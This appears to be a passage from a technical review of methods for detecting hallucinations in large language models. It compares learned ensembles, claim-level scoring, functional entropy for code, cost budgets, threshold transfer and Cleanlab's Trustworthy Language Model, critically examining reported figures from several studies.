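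### Other learned combinations from 2026

Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, chose signals on the basis of theories from neuroscience and information theory. The detector checks answers that a model bases on a supplied passage, so unlike the other scores here it needs a source text. Its four basic signals are:

- Uptake: how much more probable the passage makes the answer. If the answer's probability is 0.8 with the passage and 0.2 without it, the log of the ratio is 1.39. A low value suggests that the model ignored the passage.
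- Stress: how much an NLI model's verdict on a claim changes when the claim is reworded.
- Conflict: how strongly a reworded claim contradicts the answer.
- Rationalization: how many words the model's explanations of a claim have in common.

Bhatt later added three features. The first adjusts uptake for the share of names and numbers in the answer, the second adjusts stress for the length of the passage, and the third adjusts conflict for words such as "definitely" and "perhaps". On 200 examples, half of them hallucinations, a formula without fitted weights had an AUROC of 0.802, and a plain average had 0.48. A random forest reached 0.827 with the basic signals and a composite of them, and adding the three features raised this to 0.867. Rationalization did not help, apparently because the model could explain false claims as consistently as true ones.

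These results are preliminary. With 100 examples of each kind, an AUROC near 0.85 has a margin of error of about 0.05, and the paper describes no separate test set. It also gives two AUROCs for boosted trees, 0.822 and 0.763, on what appear to be the same features. Bhatt compares the forest's AUROC of 0.867 with an accuracy of 87.4% for Lynx, a 70-billion-parameter judge, but AUROC and accuracy are different measures. The forest's accuracy was 81.5%, and Lynx's was measured on the full benchmark of about 15,000 examples.

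Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, use graded answers to limit false alarms instead of fitting weights. They need only questions that the model answers correctly. For each signal, they calculate how unusual a new case would be among these questions:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of correct cases at least as suspicious}}{1 + \text{number of correct cases}}$$

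This p-value also puts all the signals on one scale. The method then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. With $K$ signals and an allowed false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the limit for the $j$-th smallest is

$$\frac{\alpha}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{K}} \times \frac{j}{K}$$

apart from a small correction for the number of correct cases. The method raises an alarm if any p-value is at or below its limit.

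With five signals and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the limits for the p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.009, 0.018, 0.026, 0.035 and 0.044. Five p-values of 0.03 raise an alarm because the fourth smallest is below 0.035, but one p-value of 0.03 with four of 0.5 does not. The method can therefore respond to one extreme signal or to several moderately suspicious ones. The limits allow for correlated signals, but this makes the method miss some errors.

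With enough correct cases, the method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level with high probability, if new questions resemble the old ones. It does not guarantee how many errors it will catch. In tests on several open-weight models, its average AUROC was higher than that of any single signal, simple averaging, or voting. But the experiments used ROUGE-L to grade answers, a word-overlap measure that matched human judgement poorly in *The Illusion of Progress*. They also graded each question by whether most of its sampled answers were right, so the method predicts whether a question is likely to cause errors, not whether a particular answer is wrong.

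## Combined scores for long answers and for code

A biography can contain thirty separate claims, some true and some false, and a single score of 0.6 doesn't show a reader which ones to doubt. In one example, Bakman and colleagues split a biography of the American actor Andrew Shue, written by Llama 3 8B, into 25 claims. The biography correctly describes Shue as an actor and former professional soccer player, but it also credits him with Emilio Estevez's part in *The Breakfast Club* and with a role in *Mallrats*, a film he wasn't in.

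Agreement between whole answers is also harder to interpret. Two sampled biographies can mention different facts and both be accurate, so a difference between them does not necessarily indicate an error.

### Scoring each claim

Claim-level scoring has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each a sentence that makes sense on its own.
2. Software computes one or more signals for every claim.
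3. A fixed or fitted rule combines the signals for each claim.
4. If the whole answer needs a score, the claim scores are averaged.

Suppose a short answer about Canberra makes four claims. "Support" is the share of five new samples that back the claim, and the last column weights the two signals equally. The numbers are invented.

| Claim | Support | Self-assessment | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
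| It is the capital of Australia | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| It was founded in 1913 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Walter Burley Griffin designed it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| It lies on the Murray River (false) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 |

Few samples mentioned the true claim about Griffin, so support alone ranks it below the false claim. The combined score ranks the true claim higher, and a threshold of 0.5 removes only the false one. The average for the whole answer is 0.69.

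The lowest claim score, 0.35, is a more cautious summary of the answer than the average, but usually a less accurate one. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) that using the minimum instead of the average lowered the score's correlation with an answer's actual accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17.

The results also depend on how the answer is split. Scoring whole sentences is simpler, but one false detail can make a whole sentence wrong. In biographies by GPT-4o mini, 65% of the claims were right but only 35% of the sentences. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, the best AUROC was never above 0.72 for sentences, while for claims it ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. But splitting an answer into claims can count one mistake several times. The Shue biography's error about *Mallrats* became three claims: that he starred in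 it, that he starred alongside Jason Lee, and that he starred alongside Jeremy London.

### Support from other samples, and graphs of claims

To measure support, an NLI model estimates the probability that each sampled answer entails the claim, and the method averages these probabilities:

$$\text{support}(c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, c)$$

Here $c$ is the claim and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the samples. A sample that doesn't mention the claim lowers the claim's support. BSDetector looks only for contradictions, so it counts such a sample as agreement. Bouchard and colleagues compared the two approaches on claims from five models, using 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. The entailment score had the higher AUROC in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A likely reason is that a model invents different details in each sample, so most other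 samples omit an invented detail without contradicting it.

A more elaborate method builds a graph. It collects the distinct claims from all the samples and links each claim to every sample that supports it. A claim's score is then its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is. The simplest version, degree centrality, is the support score again. Closeness centrality also takes indirect links into account:

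$$\text{closeness}(c) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\text{sum of distances from } c \text{ to everything else in the graph}}$$

where $n$ is the number of claims. The numerator is the smallest possible sum, with every sample one link away and every other claim two links away. In the Canberra example, suppose that the graph contains only these four claims and that the one sample naming Griffin also includes the capital and the founding date but not the river. The claim about the capital then scores 11/11, or 1. The claim about the river scores 11/19, or 0.58, and the claim about Griffin scores 11/21, or 0.52. The order is the same as with simple support.

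The extra work also seems to gain very little in practice. In Bouchard and colleagues' ten comparisons, the best graph measure beat the best simple support score by at most 0.009. In all eight long-answer tests by Chauhan and colleagues, simple support was the best graph measure or tied for best.

Bouchard and colleagues used claim scores to shorten biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Per 100 claims, this removes about 23 of the 28 false ones but also about 27 of the 72 true ones, more than a third of the correct content.

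### Asking a new question about each claim

Most confidence scores were designed for a short question and a short answer. Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of applying them to a claim. For the claim that Canberra lies on the Murray River, they work as follows:

- **Original question:** keep the request "Tell me about Canberra" and treat the claim as the answer.
- **New question:** have the model write a question that the claim answers, such as "Which river does Canberra lie on?", and score the claim as the answer to that.
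- **New question and new answer:** put the new question to the model. If its answer matches the claim, score that answer. If it doesn't, give the claim the lowest possible confidence.

They tested these on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini with 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions on a wider range of subjects. Each pairing of model and dataset produced between 1,049 and 1,780 claims, which a language model graded using Google searches. Generating a new question and a new answer generally gave the highest PRR, and keeping the original question gave the lowest. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores nearly always helped, but the methods still did noticeably worse than on short trivia questions.

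Bouchard and colleagues got poor results from a similar approach. Their question-based scores had AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.65 on claims, compared with 0.67 to 0.79 for simple support. They attribute this to the small size of the claims. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian and a writer, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Questions based on whole sentences did better in seven of the ten comparisons.

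Unlike Bakman and colleagues' version, their method compares the new answers only with one another, not with the claim. If the model correctly answered "the Molonglo" every time, the false claim about the Murray would get a top score. Their method also uses only one question per claim. Their results therefore don't rule out the full version, but Bakman and colleagues didn't compare that version with simple support, so simple support has the better evidence so far.

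### Learned ensembles on long answers

Chauhan and colleagues extended their study of learned ensembles to paragraphs about 500 rivers and 84 edible mushrooms. The answers averaged about 32 claims each. For every claim, the ensembles combined stated confidence, P(True) and six graph measures, including simple support. These are the AUROCs of the best single signal and the best ensemble:

| Model | Rivers, single | Rivers, ensemble | Mushrooms, single | Mushrooms, ensemble |
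|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The best of the four ensembles beat the best single signal in all eight cases. Logistic regression, one of the four, also did, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the best ensemble afterwards. But logistic regression's average gain was only about 0.02, and boosted trees did worse than the best single signal in three cases. The gains on mushrooms are the least certain, because each test used only about 25 answers.

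On rivers, even the best ensemble put nearly three in ten pairs of claims in the wrong order. The gains were small partly because of the choice of signals. Six of the eight come from the same graph, so they tend to be wrong on the same claims. The other two were weak on rivers, where P(True) scored between 0.56 and 0.65 and stated confidence between 0.54 and 0.57.

The grading may also lower the figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each claim against the Wikipedia article on that river or mushroom, so it could have marked a true claim false because the article omits it. Confidence scores can't be expected to predict what an article omits.

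The ensembles improved calibration much more than ranking. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on rivers, ECE was 0.45 for stated confidence, 0.18 for simple support and 0.03 for logistic regression. As with short answers, some of this improvement comes from fitting to grades.

### BSDetector on long text

There is little evidence that BSDetector gives useful scores for long text. Chen and Mueller offer only a few examples and a user survey for which they give no figures.

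In one example, from legal work, BSDetector gave a score of 0.04 to a reply that wrongly said the requested information was not in the document. That reply is a single sentence, so it is hardly a test of long text. In another example, a chatbot said that Millvina Dean was the only living *Titanic* survivor, then added that she had died in 2009. The score of 0.13 is rightly low, but it covers both the false statement and the correct date of her death. Examples chosen by a method's developers also can't show how often it fails.

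Bouchard and colleagues tested a score close to BSDetector's most heavily weighted component, the NLI check for contradictions between whole answers. On biographies, its correlation with the share of true claims was between 0.18 and 0.45, depending on the model. Averaging the support for individual claims gave correlations of 0.56 to 0.73, and BERTScore gave 0.54 to 0.67 without splitting the answers into claims. The ranking was different on the science and geography questions, where the whole-answer contradiction check was the best of all the scores for GPT-4o mini.

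This suggests that a BSDetector score for a biography is at best a rough warning about the whole text, although it was not a test of the full method.

### Measuring agreement between programs

Code poses a different problem for agreement measures, because similar text can behave differently. Take three ways of adding the whole numbers from 1 to `n` in Python:

- `sum(range(n + 1))`
- `n * (n + 1) // 2`
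- `sum(range(n))`

The first two look different but always give the same result. The last looks almost the same as the first but leaves out `n`, so for `n = 3` it gives 3 instead of 6.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, found that an NLI model puts nearly all sampled programs in one group, regardless of what the programs do. Semantic entropy based on those groups was therefore close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.58 in all but one of 15 combinations of model and programming language. BSDetector's non-contradiction probability did better because it doesn't sort answers into groups, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on Python.

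Their alternative is functional equivalence, which they test by asking a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. If seven of ten sampled programs behave like the original and the other three share a different behaviour, the equivalence rate is 0.7. Functional entropy applies the semantic entropy formula to the two groups, one of eight programs including the original and one of three, and the result is converted to a confidence score of 0.76.

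No method can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so the judge makes mistakes. When Bouchard and colleagues ran the programs to check, at least 93% of those grouped together behaved alike. The judge more often separated programs that belonged together, affecting 10% to 18% of the Python programs and possibly up to 45% of the database queries. These separations make the model look less certain than it is, but Bouchard and colleagues found no sign that they lowered AUROC.

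Grading is more objective for code than for most text. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, and a database query in SQL if it returned the same result as a reference query. Tests can still miss bugs. Averaging the published AUROCs over five models from 2024 and 2025 gives:

| Signal | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional entropy | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
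| CodeBLEU (similarity of text and structure) | 0.78 | 0.67 | n/a |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Entropy at the least certain token | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Functional entropy was clearly best on Python. On Java it did no better on average than CodeBLEU, which needs no language-model judge.

Fixed combinations of token probabilities and agreement added little. CoCoA averaged 0.78 on Python, well below functional entropy. Bouchard and colleagues tried three combinations, and their tables show only one case where any of them ranked first. In that case, a version of functional entropy weighted by token probability led by 0.004 for GPT-4o mini on Java. They nevertheless state that none of the three ranked first for any model and language.

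If good tests and a safe place to run code are available, Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the program instead. A model can also write its own tests, but it may make the same mistake in both the tests and the program.

### Learned ensembles on code

Chauhan and colleagues fitted ensembles to about 1,050 Python problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. The ensembles combined signals including functional equivalence, CodeBLEU, token probabilities and self-assessment.

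| Model | Best single signal | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The ensemble scored highest in all four comparisons, by one or two points. The weighted average, logistic regression and random forest did equally well. The best single signal was the equivalence rate for three of the models and P(True) for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Using the equivalence rate alone would have lowered the score by only two or three points and required no graded programs.

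The advantage can also disappear when the type of problem changes. Chauhan and colleagues fitted ensembles to problems that require a complete program and tested them on problems that require a single function. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ensemble scored 0.79 and the best single signal scored 0.81, a difference within the margin of error. Contest problems are short and self-contained, and neither study tested code that spans several files or depends on other software.

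## What a combined score costs and how it is used

BSDetector makes eight model calls per question, seven more than a user would otherwise make. Five of the extra calls are for the samples and two are for the follow-up questions. It also runs the NLI model ten times, twice for each sample.

| Signal or score | Extra model calls | NLI passes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0 | 0 |
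| P(True), or stated confidence from a separate prompt | 1 | 0 |
| NLI agreement with five samples | 5 | 10 |
| BSDetector | 7 | 10 |

Counting calls can understate the extra computation. BSDetector prompts the model for written reasoning in all seven extra calls, while the reference answer may be only a few words. If the reference answer has 10 tokens and each of the other replies has 100, the model writes 710 tokens, 71 times as many as for the answer alone. If the reference answer also includes reasoning and has 100 tokens in total, the ratio is 8.

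The delay grows less than the cost because a system can request the reference answer and the samples at the same time, then ask the follow-up questions as soon as the reference answer arrives. The score is ready after about three calls in a row, and the system can show the answer sooner.

Each NLI pass takes little compute, but Bouchard and Chauhan advise against NLI-based signals when speed matters. The number of comparisons may explain why. They drew 15 samples per question, and semantic entropy groups those samples and the original answer by meaning. Grouping these 16 answers could take 240 passes if the software compares every pair in both directions.

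### Choosing signals within a budget

In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin and colleagues look for the best set of signals that a user can afford. Their method, cost-effective multi-scoring, needs graded answers and works as follows:

1. Compute every available signal for the graded answers and calibrate each one.
2. Give each signal a cost, counted in model calls.
3. List every set of signals whose total cost is within the budget.
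4. For each set, fit a logistic regression that combines its signals.
5. Keep the set with the lowest error on validation answers, and compute only those signals for new answers.

In symbols, the chosen set is

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S} L(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B$$

where $L(S)$ is the validation error of the set $S$, $c_i$ is the cost of signal $i$ and $B$ is the budget. Ten signals give 1,023 possible sets, but logistic regression is so fast to fit that trying every combination took Valentin and colleagues 1.8 seconds.

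The method was tested on TriviaQA answers from Mistral 7B, a small, now outdated model. SelfCheckGPT, the best single signal in this test, uses an NLI model to compare an answer with newly sampled answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability that an answer is right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better.

| Method | Budget in calls | Answers classified correctly | Brier score |
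|---|---|---|---|
| Best set | 1 | 74.9% | 0.18 |
| Best set | 3 | 75.4% | 0.17 |
| Best set | 5 | 80.1% | 0.15 |
| SelfCheckGPT alone | 10 | 80.1% | 0.14 |
| All signals | No limit | 85.9% | 0.11 |

Labelling every answer "right" would classify 68.9% correctly. The second and third calls added almost nothing, and most of the gain came at five calls, probably because five are enough for a signal based on several samples. The five-call set tied with SelfCheckGPT on accuracy, and their F1 scores differed by only 0.0005, although Valentin and colleagues write that the five-call set beat SelfCheckGPT on every measure except the Brier score. Matching SelfCheckGPT at half the cost is still useful, but using all the signals adds almost six more points.

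Combining scores saved more calls in a second test, on answers from the larger Mixtral model. SelfCheckGPT combined with P(True) did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. The saving in computation may be even larger, because P(True) needs only one word of output here, while each sample needs a whole answer.

Three other datasets already included the texts to be classified, so Valentin and colleagues had no samples to compare. On these datasets, two or three calls performed as well as the full set of signals, but even the full set classified only 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points more texts correctly than the best single signal.

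The paper describes its method as needing little graded data, but its experiment used 80% of each dataset for fitting, or about 14,000 answers for TriviaQA. The method might work with far fewer, since the learned ensembles of 2026 needed a few hundred graded answers, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Choosing the best of several answers

A confidence score can also improve the answers. The system generates several candidates, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. In an example from Chen and Mueller, a tower of 32 blocks has 4 blue blocks, twice as many yellow ones, and the rest are red. GPT-3.5 Turbo's three candidates for the number of red blocks were 24, 16 and 20. BSDetector scored the right answer, 20, at 0.929 and both wrong answers below 0.41.

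The full experiment used five candidates per question. All five share one set of five chain-of-thought samples, but each needs its own two follow-up questions, so the total is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20 calls. Chen and Mueller say this takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, but that figure seems to leave out the follow-up questions.

These are the percentages of questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered correctly, from the conference version of the paper:

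| Dataset | Single answer | Best of five | Single answer, chain of thought | Best of five, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47 | 70 | 71 | 73 |
| CSQA | 72 | 73 | 74 | 76 |
| SVAMP | 75 | 82 | 78 | 83 |
| TriviaQA | 73 | 76 | 75 | 79 |

Selecting answers with BSDetector raised accuracy on GSM8K from 47% to 70% but took twenty calls, while a single call asking the model to reason step by step reached 71%. BSDetector's samples already used chain of thought, so the selection mostly picked whichever answer written without it agreed with those samples. When the candidate answers also used chain of thought, the gain on GSM8K fell to two points, and the average gain over the four datasets was about three.

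Even that gain may be possible without BSDetector. Self-consistency, a plain vote among the samples, needs no follow-up questions and would work on GSM8K, SVAMP and CSQA. Chen and Mueller don't compare the two, so their results don't show whether choosing answers by score works better than voting.

The older Text-Davinci-003 gained less. Its accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.8% on GSM8K and from 69.8% to 70.5% on TriviaQA. Selecting among candidate answers can't help if none of them is right.

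### Checking an automated grader

BSDetector can score a language model's verdicts on answers, just as it scores any other output. Chen and Mueller tried this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It judged 600 TriviaQA answers from Text-Davinci-003 and graded 83.67% of them correctly. When it erred, it was usually too lenient. It accepted 88 of the 182 wrong answers and rejected only 10 of the 418 right ones.

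GPT-4 also rated 600 summaries as bad, fair, good or excellent, and it matched the human rating for 48% of them. With the ratings numbered from 1 to 4, its mean squared error was 0.707.

In the first experiment, people replaced GPT-4's verdicts with their own, starting with the verdicts that had the lowest BSDetector scores. On both tasks, this gave more accurate grades than reviewing the same number of verdicts at random. Chen and Mueller show the results only as curves, but the maximum benefit can be calculated for TriviaQA. If GPT-4's 98 mistakes all had the lowest scores, people would find them in 98 reviews, compared with about 16 in 98 random reviews.

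The second experiment involved no human review. Chen and Mueller drew 500 answers, dropped the 100 verdicts with the lowest scores and measured the accuracy of the rest. They repeated this 500 times. On TriviaQA, accuracy consistently reached 1.0, which they take as a sign of "completely trustworthy" evaluation. On the summaries, the error was also lower than when they kept every verdict or dropped 100 at random.

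An accuracy of 1.0 is surprisingly high. To reach it, BSDetector must have ranked all of GPT-4's roughly 82 mistakes among the 100 lowest-scoring of the 500 verdicts. That requires an AUROC of at least 0.95, but BSDetector's AUROC in the main TriviaQA experiment was about 0.82.

Dropping doubtful verdicts also biases the result, even if all the remaining verdicts are correct. Most of the dropped answers were wrong, but GPT-4 had accepted them. Between 80% and 85% of the remaining 400 would be right, although Text-Davinci-003 was right about 70% of the time overall. Chen and Mueller's stated aim was to estimate the average human grade for all 500 answers, and dropping the doubtful ones can't do that here. Human review of the same verdicts avoids the problem because it keeps the difficult answers in the average.

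### Blocking low-scoring answers

Bouchard and Chauhan call the accuracy of the answers that pass a threshold "filtered accuracy". Besides the rise from 28% to 63% on NQ-Open's Google queries, they found that a threshold of 0.6 on their best token-probability signal raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on SVAMP from 70% to 85%.

They also report precision and recall at thresholds tuned for F1, and the share of answers accepted follows from these:

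$$\text{share accepted} = \frac{\text{overall accuracy} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Each cell below gives the accuracy of the accepted answers, then the approximate share accepted.

| Score | NQ-Open | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 28% / 100% | 70% / 100% |
| Best language-model judge | 34% / 65% | 71% / 51% |
| Best black-box signal | 51% / 35% | 86% / 74% |
| Learned ensemble | 55% / 35% | 83% / 79% |

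On NQ-Open, the ensemble accepted about as many answers as the best black-box signal, and the answers it accepted were correct four percentage points more often. On SVAMP, it accepted more answers, but a smaller share were correct. The judge blocked half the SVAMP answers and improved accuracy by only one point.

Filtering by confidence score can't make a system reliable when its model is usually wrong. On NQ-Open, even filtering with the ensemble would block nearly two thirds of the answers, including a third of the correct ones, and 45% of the answers shown would still be wrong.

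The right threshold depends on the harm that each kind of mistake does. Suppose that showing a wrong answer is $c$ times as bad as withholding a right one, and that an answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Showing it is the better choice if

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If giving a wrong answer is four times as bad as withholding a correct one, the threshold is 0.8. This rule works only if the score is calibrated. BSDetector's score is not calibrated, so its users have to find a threshold by trying several on graded answers.

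### Why a threshold can fail on new questions

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another for two reasons. The first is that the model's overall accuracy can change. Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, 97% of the accepted answers are right, but if it is right 30% of the time, only 63% of them are. The score separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases.

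The second reason is that the scores can shift. Wrong answers to mathematics problems may get much lower scores than wrong answers to trivia questions, so the same threshold catches a different share of the wrong answers in each subject. Bakman and colleagues measured this shift for the 19 single methods that they later combined.

They used 500 graded answers to find the threshold that would catch a chosen share of wrong answers, such as 70%. They then applied it to 1,000 other answers and recorded the gap between the chosen share and the share that it really caught. They repeated this for targets from 0 to 100% and averaged the gaps. These are the average gaps for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with the threshold set on three different datasets:

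| Signal | Set on TriviaQA | Set on Google queries | Set on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| NLI agreement with the samples | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.141 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Most thresholds transferred well between the two sets of factual questions but badly from mathematics to trivia. With a gap of 0.255, a threshold meant to catch 70% of errors might catch only about 45%, or it might catch about 95% but also block many right answers. Stated confidence missed its targets even on TriviaQA itself, probably because the model uses so few different numbers that moving the threshold slightly can add or remove many answers at once.

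The results with GPT-4o-mini were similar for NLI agreement and P(True), and semantic entropy again transferred well. Thresholds could still transfer poorly when a scorer was trained on graded answers. For the method trained on 18,000 answers from all three datasets, the average gap with GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA was 0.048 when the threshold came from TriviaQA and 0.289 when it came from GSM8K.

In tests by Bakman and colleagues, both agreement and self-assessment signals shifted between mathematics and trivia. The researchers didn't test thresholds on combined scores, where the shifts could partly cancel if they went in opposite directions. A user would need to check this before relying on it.

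The wording of a prompt can also affect the scores. When Bakman and colleagues instructed the model to answer with confidence and avoid hesitation, many of the methods became worse at finding errors, especially those based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Agreement measures were less affected. Typing errors and earlier conversation had little effect on most methods. A developer who sets a threshold and then rewrites the system's instructions should therefore test the threshold again.

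### Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model

BSDetector's commercial successor is the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM). *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) presented it as a way to add a trust score to every answer. Despite its name, TLM calls an existing language model, such as one of OpenAI's, and scores the answer from 0 to 1. It can also score answers from any other model or from a person.

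In its technical reference, Cleanlab describes TLM's score as having the same two main parts as BSDetector's, a consistency measure based on contradictions and a self-reflection step. The consistency measure compares answers using NLI by default, but users can switch to word overlap, embeddings or a method for code. Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* adds that the score also uses token probabilities and similar statistics when TLM generates the answer itself, but not when it scores an answer from elsewhere. Cleanlab doesn't give the weights of these components in either document.

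Users choose between cost and reliability with five presets:

| Preset | Candidate answers | Consistency samples | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| High | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Medium (default) | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Low | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Base | 1 | 0 | No |

The default preset generates nine answers before self-reflection, while BSDetector generates six. The two highest presets also choose the best of several candidates, as in Chen and Mueller's experiment. Base uses the least compute, but it still applies a simpler form of self-reflection when scoring an existing answer.

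Cleanlab usually considers scores below 0.7 low and scores above 0.9 high, but says that this depends on the application. Bakman and colleagues' results support that caution. When a score is low, Cleanlab suggests replacing the answer with a statement that the system doesn't know, passing the case to a person, or generating the answer again. An AI agent can also use the score to hold a doubtful action until a person approves it. According to the FAQ, open-ended requests may get low scores even when the answer is good, because they have no single right answer.

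Cleanlab's *Python API Reference for the Trustworthy Language Model* lists two variants. TLM Lite uses one model to write the answer and another to score it, so a cheaper model can do the scoring. TLM Calibrated adjusts the scores to fit a user's existing ratings. This addresses BSDetector's lack of calibration but requires rated answers.

The published benchmarks come from the vendor, Cleanlab, which reports that choosing among candidates reduced the error rate by 27% for GPT-4o, 34% for GPT-4o mini and 10% for GPT-4. Its product overview, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)*, reports 20% reductions for both OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are presumably relative reductions, so a 27% cut would lower a 10% error rate to 7.3%. BSDetector's relative reductions with chain of thought ranged from 7% on GSM8K to 23% on SVAMP. The overview also claims three times the precision of other detectors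 for answers based on retrieved documents.

The models in those error-reduction figures are all now well out of date. Cleanlab says TLM works with any model and will improve as its base models do. The answers may improve, but the score could become less informative because agreement among samples often reveals less in stronger models.

TLM's future as a product is uncertain. In January 2026 the data-labelling company Handshake bought Cleanlab. Temkin (2026) reported in *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others* that the deal was mainly to acquire talent. Northcutt (2026) wrote in *Letter from the CEO* that the team's "singular focus" would be producing data to train frontier models. The letter says that Handshake is acquiring Cleanlab's research on evaluating language models, but not whether the TLM service will continue.

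The method may outlast the service, because anyone can use and change its code under the Apache 2.0 licence. Cleanlab created the open-source repository, *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), about six weeks before the announcement. According to its description, TLM relies on uncertainty estimation and needs no graded data or custom training. The same was true of BSDetector in 2023.
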